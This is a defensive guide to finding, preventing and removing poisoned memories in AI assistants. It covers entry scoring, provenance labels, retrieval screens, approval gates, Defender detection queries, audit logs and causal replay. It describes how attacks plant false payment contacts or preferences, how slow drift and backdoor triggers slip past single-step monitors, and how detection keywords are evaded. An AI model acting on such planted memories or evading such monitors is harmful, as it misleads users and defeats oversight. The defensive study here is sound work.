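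Faizan, of the security vendor Forcepoint, proposes scoring memory entries with fixed rules instead. Each entry starts with a rating for its source, with unknown web pages rated worst. Wording such as "from now on" adds 30 points, a contact or company the organization has never dealt with adds 30, a contradiction with an existing memory adds 40, and sensitive subjects such as payments add 20. Software can reject or quarantine a high-scoring entry, mark it as untrusted, or ask the user about it.

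This is a vendor's proposal without test results, but it has an advantage over AM-Sentry's middle policy because it can flag a false entry that contains no instruction. A false payment contact that contradicts an existing one gets 90 points before the source is considered. A genuine change of bank account gets the same 90 points, so the score is a reason to check the entry but can't show whether it is true.

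The demonstration code published with the proposal is weaker than the description. It adds 25 points for each of several word patterns and 25 if the user hasn't confirmed the entry, with a cut-off of 50. A plain statement that a supplier's account number has changed matches none of the patterns, so it scores only 25 and passes. Faizan presents the code as a proof of concept, and its weights aren't suitable for a product.

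Any scheme of this kind also needs a threshold. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), the health-record study that questioned MINJA's success rates, tested trust scores and found that too strict a threshold could block every entry, while too loose a threshold let subtle attacks through.

### While an entry is in storage

#### Provenance

If an entry includes a record of its source, later checks can treat a stranger's claim differently from the user's own words. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives the example of an entry with a digital signature, an expiry date, and a chain of records that leads back to the user's request and the tool that produced the content.

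Provenance fails most easily when the model rewrites the text as a note, because the note then looks like the assistant's own work. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering. It proposes that software outside the model record the true origin, and that every note derived from untrusted content inherit the untrusted label. Content with that label can't authorize an action. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry so that it persists across sessions. It also warns that labels need cryptographic protection, because anyone who can write to the store unnoticed could change them.

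Inherited labels spread quickly, so if an assistant reads email every morning, nearly everything it learns may soon count as untrusted. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that models mix and paraphrase their inputs, which can lose labels, but that treating everything derived from outside content as untrusted would block much of an agent's useful work. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, proposes labelling each entry separately instead of giving a whole session its worst label. This would preserve more useful memories, but the software would have to work out which input influenced which entry.

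Even an accurate record of a claim's origin doesn't prove that the claim is true. If a fraudster takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends false bank details, the record will correctly show that they came from the supplier's address.

#### Separation and expiry

Keeping memories separate limits how far a false entry can spread. *AgentKernel* keeps each agent's memory private unless someone explicitly shares it, and MITRE's Memory Hardening entry (AML.M0031) recommends limits by user, agent and session. A company can also separate memories by task, so that the assistant it uses for web research doesn't share a memory with the one that pays bills.

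Separation means that people have to tell each assistant the same things. It also helps least when the false entry arrives and does its damage in the same job. For example, a firm's accounts assistant has to both read suppliers' emails and handle their payments.

An expiry date limits how long an entry can do harm. In the earlier illustration, an entry that never disappeared affected an average of five of the next 100 sessions. If software deleted it after 20 sessions, the average would be one. The designer's Tallow note took three weeks to have any effect, so deleting unconfirmed preferences after two weeks would have stopped it.

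It would also delete genuine preferences that she mentions only occasionally. Shorter lifetimes for unconfirmed entries are a reasonable compromise if copies keep the original date. Otherwise the assistant could extend an old entry's lifetime by restating it in a new note.

### When the assistant recalls and uses an entry

#### Checking again

Checks at retrieval can use information that wasn't available when a memory was stored, such as the current request and the other entries retrieved. In tests by Gao and colleagues, giving less weight to unreliable sources cut the success rate of split attacks from 51.73% to 17.04%, because those attacks usually need several pieces to be retrieved together. The same defence hardly affected the other two kinds of attack.

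Another approach is to compare related memories and distrust any that disagree with the rest. A defence called A-MemGuard compares the reasoning recorded in an agent's past tasks. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), it fails when an attacker floods the memory with forged entries that agree with each other, because they become the majority. The paper proposes a rival defence, so an independent test of this claim would be useful. Torres and colleagues add that A-MemGuard doesn't suit memories that consist of facts, which have no reasoning to compare.

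#### Treating memories as data

Many products put recalled memories into the system prompt, which models tend to treat as their most trusted input. Das and colleagues point out that a planted entry can therefore get past defences built for tool output. A safer design puts memories in a separate, labelled part of the context and tells the model to use them as information, never as instructions. Because this design relies on the model following an instruction, it needs testing on each model and against attacks that adapt to it.

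AM-Sentry's retrieval screen goes further and removes suspicious entries before the assistant sees them. A second model drops any entry that is irrelevant, contradicts trusted information, contains claims from an outside source that the model can't verify, or contains instructions from an untrusted source. It can keep instructions from trusted sources, so people can still give assistants standing orders, such as to copy an accountant on invoices.

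With the strictest write policy and the screen together, the average share of GhostWriter attacks that changed the agent's behaviour was below 12% for three of the models and 20% for Llama. Without a defence, about 60% of the planted memories that the agent retrieved changed its behaviour.

Measured usefulness fell only slightly. On the agent A-Mem, the score for how closely answers matched a reference fell by at most 0.04 with three of the models and stayed close to the baseline with DeepSeek. Some other agents lost more, particularly with Llama. The test covered one simulated working week with 32 emails and calendar events, so it can't show what an assistant would forget over months of use.

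Torres and colleagues conclude that the strictest version of the defence almost completely blocks the attack on most models. This overstates the result, since roughly one attack in ten still gets through. They also tested the defence only against attackers who didn't know about it, and chose the weights in its formulas by intuition.

#### Fresh approval before important actions

Suppose a poisoned entry gets through every earlier check. Software can still stop the assistant from acting on it. The last rule in the table from Das and colleagues does this in four steps:

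1. A session becomes untrusted when the assistant reads outside content or recalls an untrusted memory.
2. It stays untrusted until it ends.
3. Every memory written in an untrusted session is labelled untrusted.
4. The software blocks all sending tools in an untrusted session.

The researchers prove that the attack can't succeed if the software follows these steps. The planted text arrives in an email, so the assistant stores it with an untrusted label. When the assistant recalls it weeks later, that session becomes untrusted too, and the software blocks the email to the attacker. The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but it assumes that no label is ever lost, so it doesn't cover a laundered memory, which no longer carries its untrusted label.

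This restriction greatly limits an email assistant, which can't read a message and then answer it without a person stepping in. Asking for approval at step 4 would be less disruptive than a complete block, and an approval box that shows the recipient, the content and the memory behind the action would give the user a real chance to notice a problem.

Requiring approval for tool calls doesn't prevent bad advice, because the assistant calls no tool when it recommends Tallow. Showing which memory influenced an answer would help more in that case.

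### May an email assistant save a new payment contact?

In the earlier example, a building firm's assistant reads an email that gives a new payment contact for the firm's timber supplier. The firm has to decide whether the assistant may save such contacts by itself.

Letting an assistant update saved bank details from email is convenient because suppliers do change banks, and an assistant that keeps the old details may send money to a closed account. Blocking every memory write after the assistant reads email would stop it from saving a false contact, but it would also fail to save delivery dates, prices and the name of a new driver.

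The case for a check becomes clearer with rough numbers. Let q be the chance that an emailed change of payment details is false, L the loss if the firm acts on it, and c the cost of checking. If the check always works, it is worth doing when:

q × L > c

Suppose a phone call to check a change of bank details costs £5 of staff time, and a misdirected payment would cost £8,000. If the call catches every false change, it pays for itself when more than one change in 1,600 is false. If it catches only half of them, the threshold is one in 800. Changes of bank details are rare enough that the total cost of the calls is small, and the firm may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

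The assistant shouldn't save a supplier's new contact details by itself. It can prepare the change and show it beside the existing details, with the email it came from. Someone at the firm calls the supplier on a number the firm already had, because the number in the email may belong to the fraudster. If the supplier confirms the new details, the employee enters them in a record that the assistant can read but not change. The software should enforce that restriction, since an instruction in the system prompt would leave the decision to the model.

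The assistant must also take payment details only from that record, even if its memory contains others. Otherwise a false account number saved as an ordinary note about the supplier could bypass the arrangement. A second person should approve the first payment to any new account, which gives the firm another chance to catch a false number if the phone call did not.

The firm can be less strict about other information the assistant learns from email. For example, it could let the assistant save a delivery date automatically, with its source and an expiry date, because a mistake would waste a morning and the firm would soon notice.

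## Finding and removing a poisoned memory

No set of checks stops every false memory, so someone may eventually have to find one and remove it. The natural reaction is to delete the odd entry at once, but that can destroy the evidence of where it came from and leave copies in place. A better order is:

| Step | A single user | A security team |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice odd behaviour | Watch for preferences she never expressed and actions she didn't request | Collect user reports and alerts |
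| 2. Preserve the evidence | Take screenshots of the memory settings and export the chats | Copy the memory store with its dates, and export logs before they expire |
| 3. Find the entry | Read the saved memories and any sources shown under the odd answer | Search every store by meaning as well as by exact words |
| 4. Trace its source | Reread the chats from around the date of the entry | Match the entry to a conversation, document, link or tool result |
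| 5. Find what it influenced | Search later chats on the same subject, and check messages and purchases | List the sessions that recalled it, then check their tool calls |
| 6. Remove it | Delete the entry and everything that repeats it | Clean every store, or restore an earlier copy |
| 7. Close the entry route | Remove the file, link or add-on that delivered it | Quarantine the source for everyone who received it, and fix the missing control |
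| 8. Test | Ask the original question in a new chat that can use memory | Repeat the affected tasks in new sessions with the real tools disconnected |

The first step is to limit any urgent harm. If the building firm may have paid a fraudster, it should call its bank before it investigates the memory, because cleaning the memory won't bring the money back. The firm should also stop the assistant from sending, paying or deleting anything until the investigation ends.

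### Confirming that memory is the cause

An odd answer can come from the model itself rather than from memory. A ChatGPT user can check this with a temporary chat, which stays out of the chat history. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that the user chooses Personalized or Unpersonalized before sending the first message. Suppose the designer opens ten temporary chats of each kind and asks in each one which invoicing program to use. If Tallow comes up in eight of the personalized chats and none of the others, something stored about her is probably responsible. It may not be a memory, since personalized chats also use her custom instructions and plugins.

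A temporary chat is also safer for this purpose because it doesn't create or update memories, whereas a long ordinary chat about Tallow would give the assistant more about Tallow to remember.

Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references. This may reveal the planted preference. However, the explanation is another generated answer, not a record of what the model used, so a plausible explanation doesn't rule out a poisoned memory.

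A user can quickly lose evidence by deleting a chat. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat leaves the user's account immediately and can't be restored. OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with some exceptions. *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes an export option, though the available controls depend on the plan and workspace. The designer should export her data before deleting anything and screenshot her memories separately, in case the export leaves them out.

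### What the memory settings show

A poisoned memory may appear in the assistant's memory settings, but these may not show everything the assistant can recall. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that ChatGPT has separate switches for saved memories and past chats, so an old chat could still be the cause even if the list of saved memories is empty. ChatGPT can also show a summary of what it remembers, but this may omit details and sources that the memory system can use, according to a guide by AI Toolbox that was checked against OpenAI's help pages on 27 September 2026.

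The same guide describes a list of sources under personalized replies. That list may be more useful than the summary for finding a poisoned memory because the user can start from the odd answer. The available controls vary by plan, region and platform.

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a user can view and delete individual memories under Settings → Chat → Copilot chat → Manage settings → Personalization → Saved memories. Gemini also has a settings page for saved entries, and Claude shows its searches of past chats as tool calls. Users of Claude Code or OpenClaw can compare the memory files line by line with an earlier copy.

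None of these views shows whether the user authorized an entry, and a bland planted entry in a long list looks much like the genuine ones.

### Searching for suspicious links

A security team can look for attempted attacks without opening any user's saved memories. After its study of promotional links, Microsoft published three sample searches for its Defender security tools. The searches cover links in email, links in Teams messages, and clicks recorded by Safe Links, a feature that checks web addresses.

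Each search finds web addresses that contain the name of an assistant or its maker, such as "chatgpt", "claude" or "copilot". It then reads the pre-filled prompt from the part of the address labelled "q" or "prompt", and reports the link if the prompt contains "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future", "citation" or "cite".

The samples cover one week, and analysts can extend them to 30 days. A 30-day search would cover a click the designer made three weeks earlier, but not one she made two months earlier. Microsoft says teams can apply similar logic to web proxy logs, browser history and other records of web addresses, which may go back further.

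The rule misses any attack that doesn't use a pre-filled link, such as hidden text in a document or a prompt users paste. An attacker can also avoid the seven words, write in another language or put the memory instruction on the page the assistant opens. A shortened link may hide the assistant's address from a search that checks only the original link.

The rule also flags harmless links. A librarian might share a link that contains a ChatGPT prompt about how to cite a website, and "cite" is on the list. Even a correct alarm shows only that someone attempted to poison the memory, so the investigator still needs evidence that the assistant saved something.

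#### Why most alarms can be false

Poisoned links are probably rare among all links to assistants, so even an accurate rule can produce mostly false alarms. The following numbers are an illustration, since Microsoft published no accuracy figures for its searches. Suppose a company sees 10,000 links to assistants and 50 are poisoned. A rule catches 90% of the poisoned links and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

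- True alarms: 0.90 × 50 = 45
- False alarms: 0.02 × 9,950 = 199
- Share of alarms that are right: 45 ÷ (45 + 199) ≈ 18%

The rule misses five poisoned links, and more than 80% of its alarms are false. If only five of the 10,000 links were poisoned, about 2% of the alarms would be correct.

A second signal can help the team decide which alarms to check first. Suppose a memory update follows a click on 20 of the 45 poisoned links and on four of the 199 harmless ones. Of the 24 alarms with both signals, 83% are right. The team shouldn't discard the remaining alarms, which include the other 25 poisoned links, because some users' assistants may not record memory updates.

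### What the MemoryUpdated field records

Microsoft 365 Copilot provides such a signal by recording memory updates in the organization's audit log. Microsoft says analysts can find the MemoryUpdated field in Defender's search tool and in Sentinel, its product for collecting and searching security logs. They can combine the field with other records and set up alerts.

The field shows that a memory changed but doesn't show whether the change was malicious. An assistant that learns useful details about its users will make many legitimate updates. Microsoft describes it as a goal to trace a memory from its source to its effects on later interactions, so an investigator shouldn't expect the field alone to identify the hostile email or the sessions that used the memory.

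She can fill part of that gap with Copilot's interaction records. According to Microsoft, these include the user, the time, the agents involved, and the files, emails or other content that Copilot accessed. If Copilot read a supplier's email at 10:02 and updated its memory at 10:05, that email is the first thing to examine. The search should also cover earlier activity, since an assistant can update its memory long after reading the text that caused the update.

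These records have limits of their own:

- Microsoft keeps them for 180 days by default, depending on the licence and settings. A memory planted eight months ago could outlast the record of its source.
- They reach Defender's CloudAppEvents table only if the organization has enabled the app connector, as Microsoft explains. A separate Copilot connector for Sentinel, which Microsoft announced as a public preview, adds data charges.
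- They may not contain the text of the prompt. Microsoft's description of CloudAppEvents includes prompt content, but Microsoft's *Audit log activities* sends investigators to a separate tool, Content Search, for it. A team should open a sample record now rather than find out during an incident.

A missing record doesn't prove that nothing happened, either. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a way to make Copilot use a SharePoint file while leaving a gap in the audit record. Zack Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it in August 2025.

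An organization that uses another assistant should ask its vendor for records of when a memory changed, which source led to the change, and which later responses used it. A page where each employee can read her own memories can't replace these records, because an investigator may need to check hundreds of accounts.

### Why checks of single steps miss some attacks

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a sequence of steps by an agent with memory. The colleague's article for The Conversation, reprinted by Stuff, lists four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Checks of individual steps could miss backdoor triggering and slow drift until their effects appeared in later interactions.

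The two evade such checks for different reasons. Slow drift makes many changes, each too small to raise an alarm. Suppose an agent may approve invoices up to £200, and its monitor raises an alarm if the limit rises by more than £100 at once. An attacker could raise the limit by £50 twenty times, adding £1,000 without an alarm. Comparing the current limit with the original £200 would expose the change, so it helps to keep a dated copy of the memory.

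An agent with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular event triggers the backdoor. In the article's example, a notebook entry lists a certain person's requests as already approved. The entry has no effect until that person makes a request, so watching the agent on the day the entry was written would not reveal the backdoor.

The researchers also found that some attacks looked less worrying at one stage than at the stage before, and only later developed fully, so a few days of good behavior by the assistant isn't enough reason to close a case.

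The article doesn't name the models or give detection rates, so a team can't use it to estimate how many attacks its own monitor would miss. But Gao and colleagues found a similar weakness in checks made before an entry is stored. Both results support checking an agent's memory and actions over a longer period.

### Linking an entry to the actions it caused

An assistant may recall a dozen memories before it acts, and only one may be responsible. An investigator can test them by repeating the task with one memory removed each time. For memory i, she compares two probabilities of the harmful action A:

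Dᵢ = P(A with all the memories) − P(A without memory i)

If the assistant recommends Tallow in 80% of replays with all the memories and in 10% of replays without the Tallow note, D for that note is 0.7. The other notes should have values near zero. The replays need to run on copies of the session with simulated tools, so that the test doesn't send a real payment.

Two 2026 papers build on this kind of causal test. *MemAudit* combines it with a search for structural anomalies in the memory store, and is meant for use after an attack. *DriftGuard* estimates each recalled memory's contribution while the agent is running, which adds overhead to ordinary use. Even the simple version of the test requires 260 runs for 12 memories with 20 replays per condition, 20 with all the memories and 240 with one missing.

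Removing one memory at a time can also miss the poisoned entries. If two entries both say that the designer prefers Tallow, removing either one may change nothing, so both will seem harmless. The investigator should therefore group entries with the same meaning and remove the whole group. Yang and colleagues found that planted text can multiply in memory, so duplicates are a realistic problem.

#### Finding the affected sessions

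To know which sessions to examine, the investigator needs a record of what the assistant recalled. A log of tool calls provides this only if the assistant used a tool to search its memory. Many products insert memories into the context automatically, and *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out that tool-call logs don't record this. The developer can fix this by logging automatic retrieval as a separate event.

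If there is no such log and the product loads the entry in every session, the investigator should treat every session since the write as possibly affected. She can start with payments, outgoing messages, deleted files and changed permissions, because these may need urgent correction. A logged memory search before a harmful action doesn't prove an attack, since agents also search their memories during normal work.

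### Why deleting the entry may not work

A planted claim can survive in at least four places after someone deletes the original entry.

A planted instruction may survive in a summary. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research group Unit 42, demonstrates an attack in which the instruction ended up in the agent's summary of the session. Deleting the page or message that started the attack would leave that summary in place.

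A poisoned memory may survive as copies in entries that the assistant wrote later. In tests of A-MEM by Yang and colleagues, some sessions recalled only these copies, so deleting the original entries wouldn't have protected them. A search for the exact wording can miss copies because memory systems also store planted text in paraphrases and fragments.

Old chats are another place to check. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. To remove remembered information from ChatGPT, the user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where she first shared the information. She also has to remove it from the memory summary, other regular and archived chats, files in her library and connected apps. The designer would have to delete, not just archive, the chat in which the assistant summarized the page and the one in which it recommended Tallow.

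Finally, the assistant may still have access to the document that poisoned its memory. If a hostile email stays in the bookkeeper's inbox, the assistant can read it again and save the same payment contact. A team should remove the email from every inbox that received it and keep a copy as evidence where no assistant can read it.

A background process can also restore a deleted claim. OpenClaw moves selected material from its daily notes into MEMORY.md, so a claim deleted from MEMORY.md but left in the notes may return. OpenAI says deletions and memory updates can take time to spread through ChatGPT, so a test a minute later may still use the old information. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.

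### Deleting one entry, restoring a copy or wiping everything

The best method depends on how confidently the investigator can identify the false entries and date the first one:

| Method | What the user loses | How it can fail | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one entry | Almost nothing | Copies and summaries remain | The entry is recent, its source is known and no later session used it |
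| Return to an earlier copy | Everything learned since that copy | The copy already contains the false entry, or covers only one store | The first write has a reliable date and the product keeps old versions |
| Wipe everything | All the assistant's memories | Chats, documents or configuration files plant the entry again | Nobody can tell which entries are genuine, or the assistant can do serious harm |

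The designer can reasonably delete just the Tallow note and the two related chats. Clearing the assistant's whole memory over one biased recommendation would erase years of useful preferences for little benefit.

The building firm has more at stake. If its assistant's memory is in files with a saved history, it can restore the last copy from before the hostile email arrived. It can then compare that copy with the poisoned version and put back genuine changes, such as new delivery dates, one at a time. The firm should choose the copy by the date of the first poisoned write. The first odd answer came two weeks later, so a copy from just before that answer could restore the false contact.

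Wiping an assistant's memory is simple, but it may not remove everything. Deleting every saved memory in ChatGPT would leave past chats, which have a separate setting. Deleting an agent's memory files would leave any lines that an add-on had written to the agent's configuration. In Microsoft 365, an administrator may be able to find and remove Copilot data with eDiscovery, the tool organizations use to find records for legal and compliance purposes, but should confirm that the search covers saved memories as well as conversations.

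### Testing the clean-up

The test needs a new session, because the old thread may still contain the planted text. That session must also be able to use memory. In ChatGPT, an Unpersonalized temporary chat would pass the test even if the false entry were still in memory, so the designer should choose Personalized.

One normal answer is weak evidence that the poisoned memory is gone. If a surviving copy makes the assistant recommend Tallow in 10% of relevant chats, 20 independent tests would still miss it about 12% of the time, and 50 tests about 0.5% of the time. A private user won't run 50 tests to choose invoicing software, but a team can automate them for an assistant that handles payments.

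The requests should include the subject of the planted entry, any known trigger and some ordinary work. The team should repeat them after background updates have run, checking both the answers and the stored memory each time. If the false entry comes back, its date and the records of that session may show which copy or document the first clean-up missed.
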